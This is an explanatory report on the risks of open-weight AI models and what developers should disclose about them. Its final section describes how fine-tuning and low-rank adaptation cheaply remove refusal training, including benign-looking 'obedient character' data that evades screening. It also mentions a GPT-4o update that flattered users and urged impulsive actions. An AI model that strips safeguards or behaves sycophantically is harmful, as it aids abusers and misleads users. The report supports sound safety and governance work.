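# Disclosing foreseeable threats and mitigations for open-weight AI models, including malicious fine-tuning

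## Open weights, misuse and why release cannot be undone

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its code and training data are public. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and change it. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers its developer controls, and people use it through a website or a programming interface.

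A developer cannot take back weights once it has published them, so before release it has to consider who might use the model for harm, how they might do it, and what would hinder them. The measures it takes, called mitigations, include safeguards, which aim to stop the model from helping with harm, as well as use policies, licences, staged release and guidance to companies that build on the model. Disclosing foreseeable threats and mitigations to the public matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because much of the work of limiting harm passes to outsiders who did not see how the developer trained or tested the model.

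### Safeguards inside the model and around it

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The model's weights, which number in the billions in a large model, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer feeds the model trillions of word fragments, compares each prediction with the fragment that followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Most of what a model can later do with chemistry or computer code comes from this stage. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence for this and add that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

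A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of refusing requests. Developers train that habit in afterwards, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters reward refusing requests for bomb-making instructions, the model learns to refuse such requests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, distinguish this from keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, since a model can refuse a question and still hold the answer in its weights.

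Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical letters so that it writes better ones. Malicious fine-tuning uses the same procedure to remove refusals or strengthen a dangerous capability. It is the most common form of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activity in ways that weaken its safeguards.

Filters work differently. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads the user's request before the main model receives it, or reads the answer before the user does, and blocks what looks harmful. Companies stack these layers so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an input filter, the model's own refusals and an output filter each miss one harmful request in ten, and that their misses are unrelated. All three together then let through one request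 in a thousand. (Real attackers look for wording that defeats several layers at once, so the true figure would be worse.)

Someone who downloads the weights does not have to run the filters. In the invented example, the refusals are then the only safeguard left, and one harmful request in ten gets through even without tampering. The refusals are encoded in the weights, which the user can edit. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

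### What a developer can still do after release

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open and closed models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* names four kinds of power that a developer permanently gives up when it publishes a model's weights.

| | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded model |
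|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Every request crosses the developer's machines, so the developer can search the traffic for signs of misuse. | The model runs on private machines, out of the developer's sight. |
| Blocking users | The developer can check who its customers are and close an abuser's account. | The user has no account to lose. |
| Patching | A retrained model or a better filter protects against the next request from every user. | The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who hold the old one can go on using it. |
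| Recall | The developer can switch the model off or restore an earlier version. | Taking down the download page leaves existing copies working, and their holders can pass them on. |

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate the last row. On 25 April, the company updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 28 April, OpenAI began withdrawing the update and returning users to an earlier version. The company needed nobody's cooperation to do this because every conversation ran on servers it controlled.

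OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released the same year after fine-tuning it for harm as a test. When Casper and colleagues compared the two cases, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from the model-hosting site Hugging Face. If someone had found a fault as serious as GPT-4o's, OpenAI could have published a warning and a better model, but it could not have changed or withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

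The closed column of the table lists powers that developers do not always use well. Cleverly worded requests can also get past the safeguards of closed models. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten attempts succeeded in about half of cases, based on developers' figures for models up to July 2025. The difference is that the developer of a closed model can learn from a successful attack and respond to it.

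Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can keep filters on and close accounts much as the original developer would. These companies can also drop a model, which has some value because casual users lose easy access to it. But a determined abuser can avoid these companies by renting bare computing power or buying hardware.

One person may fine-tune a released model, another may merge it with a second model, and a third may compress the result to fit a laptop, each publishing a modified copy. Casper and colleagues point out that these chains of modification often cross national borders, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm, and that any single contributor can introduce a harmful behaviour. Researchers struggle even to learn how far a model has spread and what people do with it.

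### The main misuse concerns

Developers analyse misuse with threat models, which describe who might misuse a model, what skill and money they would have, how they would do it and what harm could result. Four kinds of harm come up most often, and the type of evidence varies between them.

Attackers can use a model to find software flaws, write code that exploits them, or carry out a multi-step break-in. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the time between when Firefox's developers publish a security fix and when users receive it. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

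The fear about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could help someone with little training do work that now takes an expert. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. This is evidence only that such help is possible, and it comes from companies that could still monitor their users.

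Modified copies of open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, as both Casper and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues note.

Fraud needs no rare expertise, so the main worry is that models make it cheap to commit at scale. A model can write persuasive messages in the victim's own language and keep up many conversations at once, and related models can imitate voices and faces.

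### What open weights are good for

Open release also brings benefits that a closed service cannot fully match. According to AISI, an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data back to the provider, adapt it to a particular task, and pay only for computing. A company can also build a product on a downloaded model without worrying that the provider will alter or retire it. The developer's inability to patch or recall the model, a drawback in the comparison above, is therefore an advantage for honest users.

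Open-weight models can be much cheaper to run than closed ones. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, at the developer's advertised prices. A run of the same length cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight, though neither got as far as the better Claude model. Low prices help attackers as much as they help defenders who want to test their own networks.

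Open weights also benefit research, including safety research. Some experiments require access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders can get only from the weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best of its time. They also list spreading power as a benefit, since a few companies would otherwise decide who may use advanced AI and for what. Bengio and colleagues add that developers of closed models often adopt techniques that others first developed on open models, including methods for reducing risk.

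### Marginal and absolute risk

How much weight a developer gives to the dangers depends on whether it measures marginal or absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technology make possible. Absolute risk is the total risk that a model poses, whatever else is available.

An invented example shows how much marginal and absolute risk can differ. A developer asks 100 volunteers to write a scam message good enough to fool a bank clerk. With only a search engine, 10 succeed. With the best open-weight model already online, 55 succeed, and with the developer's new model, 60 do. The marginal risk of releasing the new model counts only the 5 additional successes, while the absolute risk counts all 60.

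Either measure is misleading on its own. The absolute figure includes 55 successes that people could have had without the new model, and withholding the model would prevent few of them. The marginal figure does not show how risk builds up across releases. If ten developers in turn had each released a model that added 5 successes, the total would have risen from 10 to 60, yet each developer could truthfully have reported a small marginal risk.

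The estimated risk of a release also depends on what the developer compares it with. Suppose a closed model could write better scam messages than the open-weight model, but its filters stop nearly all such requests, so a fraudster gains little from it. A developer that compares its open-weight release with the closed model's unfiltered ability will understate how much the release helps fraudsters.

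### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between the best open and the best closed models directly affects marginal risk and gives the world some warning. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on an index that combines general benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

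Such figures depend on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a stronger open model appears. Averaging over time reduces this effect, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the mean lag since January 2026 at four months on its own general index. Both methods count from the day a closed model becomes public. Companies may have had equally strong private models for some time by then, in which case the delay between a capability's first existence and its open release is longer.

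The lag is greater in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind that estimate as 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April. The leading closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests, and the comparison predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

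AISI's own testing in July put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws. It lagged further on simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. On one network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. In its tests on new and better-defended networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held while openly available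 models have become more capable.

AISI argues that the lag gives defenders a few months to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The lag also helps a developer about to publish weights see what the release would add. Ergo came out on 1 December, nearly four weeks after the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro, so in general ability it gave abusers little that they could not already download. A general score is not enough to establish whether the same is true for a particular danger such as biology. The lag also makes many threats foreseeable to the developer, because closed models have usually reached a given level months before an open-weight model does. The tests and incidents published by the closed models' developers give early notice of what people may try to do with the open-weight model.

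## What a developer should publish about threats and mitigations

A developer that foresees how people might misuse its model can describe that misuse for those who will have to deal with it: companies that host the model or build on it, researchers who test it, and defenders such as a bank's fraud team. Developers currently have few examples to follow. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none. Researchers and non-profit bodies have made several proposals for what a developer should publish, and these agree on most of what to include.

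### The parts of a useful disclosure

A disclosure should first describe the people the developer is worried about and the money, skill and equipment it assumes they have. A safeguard that deters a casual user may not delay a well-funded group for even a day, so readers can't tell what "safe" means without knowing whom the developer had in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

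When METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, it asked how much computing power, expertise and data OpenAI assumed a poorly resourced attacker would have. OpenAI published a definition, which let METR identify a case outside it. A biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own work and publish the result for others to build on.

The developer should next describe each route from the model to the harm. For an open-weight model, the routes include fine-tuning it, editing its weights and running it without its filters. Some routes involve no bad intent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training and standard tests often missed the change. The harm can also occur in other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that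 attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

A developer should publish the new model's results next to those of a baseline, meaning the models and tools an attacker could use instead. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, uses both open and closed models for comparison. Publishing both sets of results lets readers see the absolute risk and the marginal risk (the increase over the baseline), which can each mislead alone. The developer should also date the comparison, because the marginal risk falls if another company later releases a stronger open model, even though the first model is no safer.

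The developer should state what it tested and on which version of the model. It may have versions from before and after refusal training, with and without filters, and a result for one does not apply to another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends version-locked checkpoints, saved copies of the weights that nobody alters afterwards. METR asked OpenAI to separate test failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability. If someone removes the refusals, only the second kind of failure is likely to remain.

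A developer should disclose each mitigation along with the conditions under which it fails. For refusal training, for example, the developer should report how much fine-tuning it took to remove the refusals. For training data filtering, it should report how much data it removed and how much computing the filtering used. Some studies found that filtering out dangerous biology greatly reduced a model's knowledge of the subject, while a test on gpt-oss found one version of the method ineffective. Casper and colleagues note that precise comparison is difficult because model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models, often omit these figures.

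Some protections depend on companies that host the model or build products with it, so the developer should list which ones it has left to them. Otherwise, the developer and the host may each assume that the other is handling fraud. The developer should also describe the risk that remains after all the mitigations and state what it did not test.

A disclosure also needs a contact address for reporting problems and a description of how the developer will handle reports. The developer of an open-weight model has no user traffic of its own to search, so it learns about misuse mostly from other people.

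### Six steps for analysing a threat

Much of this threat analysis follows a method from computer security. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts it into a six-step framework for open models. One of the paper's two worked examples covers the use of AI to turn pictures of real people into sexual images without their consent.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources. In the example, individuals or organised online groups make images of people they know and of public figures.
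2. Establish the existing risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
3. List the existing defences. Social media companies can limit the spread of such images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates their removal across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the modified copy, non-experts find it much easier to use than Photoshop. Several real incidents had already caused clear harm.
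5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible. Authorities and platforms can still act against copies made for this purpose and against the images themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

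The paper concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case, but not in the case of software that automatically searches for security flaws. Attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use them too, and the paper reported no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models.

That second conclusion dates from February 2024 and rested on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Lee's 2026 attacks on Firefox with an open-weight model give good reason to repeat the analysis, though they do not prove that the balance has shifted. Because the paper stated its assumption, readers can tell which part of the argument needs checking.

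Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those studies could not establish a marginal risk on their own, not that the studies were wrong. One of them found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Such information was also on the public internet, so the study did not show how much the models added.

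The framework has two stated limits: it covers only known threats, and it provides no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or the downsides of withholding the model. A developer could therefore complete all six steps and still have no rule for deciding whether to release the model. The steps also don't specify how to measure what a model can do after someone has modified it.

The paper that presents the framework also advises developers to disclose both the safety practices they carry out and those they recommend or delegate to others, because nobody has settled how developers and users of open models should divide responsibility for safety. A company choosing a model can then see which protections the model already has and, if anyone has measured it, how well they work. The company can add missing protections itself or negotiate for them.

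### What later proposals added

In April 2024 the non-profit Partnership on AI and the software platform GitHub held a workshop on which organisations in the value chain should do what to reduce risks. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang) lists 15 mitigations drawn from the workshop, grouped under preventing, detecting and responding to misuse. For each mitigation, it names the kinds of organisation that should act and the obstacles they will face. To counter the sexual images in the earlier example, a developer can screen its training data, a hosting service can remove models made to generate such images, and a social media company can limit their spread.

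Several of the 15 recommendations directly concern disclosure. Srikumar and colleagues want developers to give guidance on intended uses, known limits and safe ways to build on the model, and to set up secure channels for reporting incidents. They suggest that tests before release can include fine-tuning the model to behave as badly as possible. They also want each developer to publish a policy on when it would withdraw a model.

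The same paper distinguishes misuse from reckless use, in which careless or uninformed people cause harm. Good documentation can prevent a hospital from relying on a model for a task it does badly, but it will not stop a fraudster, who has no reason to follow the guidance. A developer should therefore not count its advice to deployers as a defence against deliberate misuse.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) groups mitigations by where they are applied, which largely determines how easily a user can remove them. Some are in the model itself, such as the effects of filtered training data. Others, such as filters, are placed around the model and help mainly against accidents and unskilled abusers. The rest are procedures, such as audits, documentation and staged release.

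The institute's technical staff rated careful selection of training data among the most important measures for reducing risk, and full-access audits among the most important for measuring it. In a full-access audit, the auditor can change the weights as an attacker would, instead of only sending the model questions. The staff describe their ratings as best guesses, and the institute took part in some of the data-filtering research that supports the rating for data selection. The staff have also written an example checklist of questions that a developer could use to summarise its approach.

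Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, are more concerned with whether a developer should publish the weights. They propose tiers of release, in which a model becomes more widely available as its developer demonstrates that wider release is safe. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials would get it, much as approved researchers get access to the medical database UK Biobank. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them access to the weights.

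In a tiered system, the developer's account of threats and tests is evidence for the release decision, so the developer has to produce it before releasing the weights. Özcan and colleagues illustrate the current lack of common standards with two models from 2025. They report that Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but did not disclose the specific tests and thresholds. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. General ability doesn't reliably indicate weapons risk, and without comparable tests outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had been too cautious or DeepSeek too lax.

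*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a form for developers to fill in, called a safety card, which the researchers designed after surveying 500 model cards. Much of the form covers a model's heritage, meaning which earlier model the developer started from, which other models wrote or graded its training examples, and how far those models shaped its refusals. A model trained on the outputs of another company's model may inherit blind spots that its developer cannot fully describe, and the form has a space for admitting this.

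The card also covers how the model responds to harmful requests, including requests disguised as fiction or spread over several turns. A section on open-weight risks can record which method bypassed the safeguards and how much effort it took. The card applies to only one release, so anyone who fine-tunes the model and republishes it should run new tests and update or replace the card. The card ends with a contact for safety concerns, a process for reporting weaknesses responsibly and a date for the next review.

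The form is detailed but has no field for the attacker's assumed resources or for what people could already do with other models. A developer worried about biological weapons or cyberattacks would need to add the first four steps from Kapoor and colleagues.

### Where the proposals agree and differ

All five sources acknowledge that users can strip safeguards from an open-weight model, and none treats publishing the weights as sufficient transparency. The Partnership on AI, the UK institute and Chae and colleagues all include tests of attempts to remove the safeguards. Their agreement is useful because they started from different concerns: who is responsible, which techniques work, and how to document a model.

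Kapoor and colleagues base their analysis on marginal risk, while the tiers in *Beyond the Binary* depend on thresholds for how dangerous a model is, which is closer to absolute risk. If a new model is dangerous but no more so than one already online, the first approach would give little reason to withhold it, but the second might still lead to restrictions. A disclosure that reports both marginal and absolute risk lets supporters of either approach reach their own conclusion.

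Opinions also differ on how important measurements are. Chae and colleagues' card makes benchmark scores optional and gives priority to where the model came from. The UK AI Security Institute says that measuring the worst an attacker could achieve through fine-tuning is a crucial step before an open release. The institute's position is stronger for the severe harms it has in mind, because readers cannot judge from its origins alone how much a model would help an attacker.

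Sources also disagree about sharing training data. Kapoor and colleagues argue that access to it would speed up research and make some results easier to check, and the Partnership on AI suggests that developers consider opening it to researchers and auditors. Özcan and colleagues warn that publishing the data alongside the weights can make the model easier to retrain for harm.

### A disclosure for an invented model

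The table below is an example disclosure for Tern-70B, a fictional chat model with 70 billion weights. It covers only one threat, and all the figures are invented. A full disclosure would give the same information for fraud, biological weapons and any other serious threat the developer could foresee.

| Part | Entry for Tern-70B |
|---|---|
| Actors and resources | One person or a small group who can follow a fine-tuning guide but cannot write attack code unaided, with up to $5,000 for computing. The analysis leaves out state agencies and criminal groups that employ machine-learning engineers. |
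| Route to harm | The attacker fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing, runs it privately, and uses published security fixes to work out attacks on organisations that have not yet installed them. |
| Baseline | The strongest open-weight model available on 1 May 2026, with its refusals removed in the same way, and standard security tools without a language model. |
| Tests and version | Version 1.0, identical to the published files, on 60 known software flaws in an isolated network. As released, the model produced 4 working attacks, refused 49 times, and tried and failed 7 times. With its refusals removed, it produced 21. The baseline model produced 18, and a novice with the standard tools produced 5. |
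| Mitigations and how they fail | Refusal training failed after fine-tuning that cost about $150. A separate filter blocked 54 of the 60 requests but does nothing if the user does not run it. The licence forbids attacks, but the developer cannot detect breaches on private machines. The developer left security material in the training data because defenders need the same knowledge. |
| Left to deployers | Hosting companies should run the filter, review requests for attack code and close abusers' accounts. Anyone who fine-tunes the model should repeat the refusal test, since harmless training can also weaken refusals. |
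| Remaining risk and uncertainty | An attacker with the assumed means could probably exploit about a third of flaws like these. The developer tested only in English and stopped each attempt after eight hours. |
| Reporting problems | A staffed address that replies within three working days, a public list of confirmed problems, and a review of this document on 1 December 2026. The developer can replace the download but cannot change existing copies. |

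Chae and colleagues criticise the phrase "may generate harmful content", which is all many developers would write, because it comes without test methods, observed failures or the conditions under which safety breaks down. The phrase is also true of practically every language model, so it cannot help anyone choose between models, and no test result could prove it wrong. A hosting company learns from the table that the filter is worth running, and a security team learns that it has less time to install fixes. An outside researcher can repeat the test and dispute the figures.

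Reporting refusals separately from failures matters a great deal. A developer could truthfully have reported only that Tern-70B produced working attacks on 4 of 60 flaws, and readers would have thought the model nearly harmless. The 49 refusals suggest that the low figure may not last, and the second test confirms it.

The choice of baseline has a similar effect. Tern-70B produced 16 more working attacks than the novice with standard tools, but only 3 more than the open-weight model already available, and that difference of 3 could be due to chance. If each flaw is an independent trial, chance typically moves a count of 21 out of 60 by about 3.7 in either direction, and the gap between the two models' counts by about 5.1. The developer can fairly state that it found no clear difference between the two models, but this result doesn't show that they are equally dangerous.

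A detailed disclosure can still mislead, because the developer chooses the tests and has an interest in looking careful. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for published safety measures that create an impression of safety without improving it. Chae and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend outside audits, checks by hosting platforms and tests by the wider community.

They also address the complaint that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices are expensive to produce and often fail to inform anyone. They argue that most readers of a safety card are technical people who know how to use it, but they accept that a form with too many items would defeat its purpose. Their own card has dozens of entries. A small developer might do better to fill in the eight parts above for only its two or three most serious threats.

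### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Naming a threat may give someone an idea, and explaining how a safeguard failed may save an attacker some trial and error. Srikumar and colleagues caution that outside testing can also expose a model to further danger if the developer does not manage it carefully. BSA, a software trade association, argued in comments on draft US guidance that some of the information the draft recommended sharing, such as test results and data sources, should be protected from disclosure.

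A high-level account gives attackers very little help. Anyone who follows the field already knows that fine-tuning can remove refusals. The Tern-70B table contains no training examples, settings or attack code, so a reader who wanted to misuse the model would still have to do all the work. Attackers can also download a copy and test it in private as often as they like, so keeping the results secret protects an open-weight model less than a closed one. Hosting companies and security teams often lack the time or skill to run such tests and depend on the published results.

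This reply becomes weaker as a developer publishes more detail. If a developer has trained its own model to carry out a dangerous task as a test, publishing the training examples or a full record of a successful run could save an attacker weeks. Chae and colleagues' card has a space for a bypass method that worked, and what the developer writes there can be harmless or harmful. "Further training on a small number of examples" warns deployers, while the examples themselves would give attackers a ready-made tool. A developer can decide case by case by asking whether a detail would change what a defender does, and how much work it would save someone who already has the weights.

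By that test, a developer should publish the threat, the assumed attacker, the general type of method, the cost of removing the safeguards, the results and the gaps in testing. It may reasonably withhold training examples, exact settings, transcripts of dangerous answers and the unpublished test questions. Another reason to withhold the questions is that a later model could be trained on them and score well without being any safer or more capable. BSA's position would allow developers to withhold much more. If they kept all test results and data sources private, outsiders could not check the remaining claims.

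Deciding when to disclose a weakness is harder for open-weight models than for ordinary software. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser usually tells the maker first and publishes after the fix is out. Because a developer cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, a weakness in it may never become safe to describe. A delay can still give defenders time to prepare, for example by fixing software that the model could attack. Keeping the weakness secret permanently would leave deployers relying on a safeguard that the developer knows has failed.

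A developer can show vetted reviewers material that should not be made public. To review the gpt-oss tests, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and received a detailed description of the data and tasks OpenAI had used for harmful fine-tuning, along with transcripts from an earlier model fine-tuned the same way. METR then published its recommendations and an account of how OpenAI had responded, so readers learned where the tests had been weak without seeing the dangerous material.

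A drawback of the arrangement was that OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an unpublished draft. METR did so, and reports that its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI also declined to tell even METR its thresholds for "High" capability, the level at which it considers a model able to add serious danger. It said it makes these decisions through a holistic process, although it also told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. Security is a weak reason for withholding them, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from a threshold such as "scores above the average expert on these four tests". Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied its own standard. METR asked OpenAI to open them to outside scrutiny in future.

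Government bodies could review material too sensitive for a private organisation. Özcan and colleagues suggest pairing AI safety institutes with national security agencies, so that the institutes can use classified information in their tests and pass on general guidance without revealing specific weaknesses. The public would have to take more on trust than it does with METR's published review. A developer can reduce that problem by stating what it withheld, why it withheld each item, who reviewed the material, and whether the developer could edit what those reviewers published.

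## How fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards

In the invented disclosure for Tern-70B, removing the model's refusals costs about $150. Several groups removed refusals from real models in 2023, each using less than $200 or less than an hour of computing. Developers may use 100,000 examples or more to train a model to refuse, yet fine-tuning on ten examples undid most of that training in one widely used model. Fine-tuning is so effective because it can change how a model starts its answers while leaving almost everything else unchanged.

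### What a new example changes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. Each fine-tuning example pairs a request with the answer that the person doing the training wants. The training program runs the model on the request and checks what probability it gave to the first token of that answer. It then does the same for each later token, with the earlier ones in view, and combines the results into one number, the loss:

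L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Here x is the request, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example answer, and p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability of the second token given the request and the first token. The loss is zero when the model assigns every token a probability of 1, and it grows as the probabilities fall.

The program next computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient pushes the score of the example's token up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. The upward push is therefore small if the model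 already gave the example's token a high probability, and large if it gave it a low one. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, legal or safe.

Suppose a user asks a model for a scam message. In this invented example, the model would begin its answer with "I", as in "I cannot help", with probability 0.98, and with "Sure" with probability 0.01. If the answer in the fine-tuning example starts with "Sure", that token alone adds 4.6 to the loss, and the upward push on its score is 0.99. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model can use the preceding words and was pretrained on plenty of similar text. A token with probability 0.7 adds only 0.36 to the loss and gets a push of 0.3. The push is therefore greatest where the model either refuses or complies.

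The fine-tuning examples contain different requests and facts, but each one trains the model to comply where it would have refused. Their effects on compliance therefore add up, while their effects on particular facts go in many directions. A few updates can be enough to stop the model from refusing. These updates do little to its knowledge of chemistry or computer code, since the example answers seldom contradict that knowledge.

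### The experiments of 2023

In October 2023, two groups published experiments on how fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service. The researchers gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5, and calculated the share that received the worst rating.

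Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and cost less than $0.20. For Llama-2, ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%. The ten-example run on Llama-2 updated the weights only five times.

The same researchers then wrote ten conversations with no harmful content, which trained the models to play an obedient character. When users addressed the models as that character, the share of harmful answers rose from zero to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2. None of the automatic checks they tried flagged the ten conversations. Such data is a serious problem for companies that screen their customers' training data. People who fine-tune downloaded weights face no such screening.

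*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples each, taking at most an hour per model on one graphics processor. Before fine-tuning, the models gave forbidden answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 test questions. Afterwards, every model did so at least 98% of the time. Meta had used about 100,000 examples to safety-train one of the models, Llama-2-13B-Chat. Fine-tuning it on 50 harmful examples raised its rate of forbidden answers from zero to 93.0%, and using 100 raised it to 99.5%.

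The test questions came from categories that the fine-tuning examples had not covered, so the models had not just memorised answers. Yang and colleagues trained only in English, but Llama-2's rate of forbidden answers also rose in other languages, from 19.5% to 98.5% in Chinese and from 19.0% to 92.5% in French. Both results fit the idea that fine-tuning removes a general tendency to refuse. The model's average score on six tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 55.8 to 55.1.

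### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, which once kept it out of reach for most people. A cheaper method came from Microsoft researchers who wanted to make ordinary customisation affordable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, called it low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is, trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

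W′ = W + BA

If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it has 67,108,864 entries. With a rank of 16, B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, so together they have 262,144 entries, about 0.4% as many as W. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so the update can change every entry, but only in combinations of 16 patterns. B starts filled with zeros, so the model behaves exactly as released until training begins.

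Hu and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the changes fit in a 35-megabyte file, about one ten-thousandth the size of the full model. Users can share this file separately or add BA to W permanently, which produces a model with the same size and speed as the original.

The method works because many useful changes to a model are simple compared with the model itself. Removing refusals appears to be one of them. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes fine-tuning a model ten times the size of the Llama-2 that Qi and colleagues used, for less than $200 and on one graphics processor. The fine-tuned model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its performance on two general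 benchmarks.

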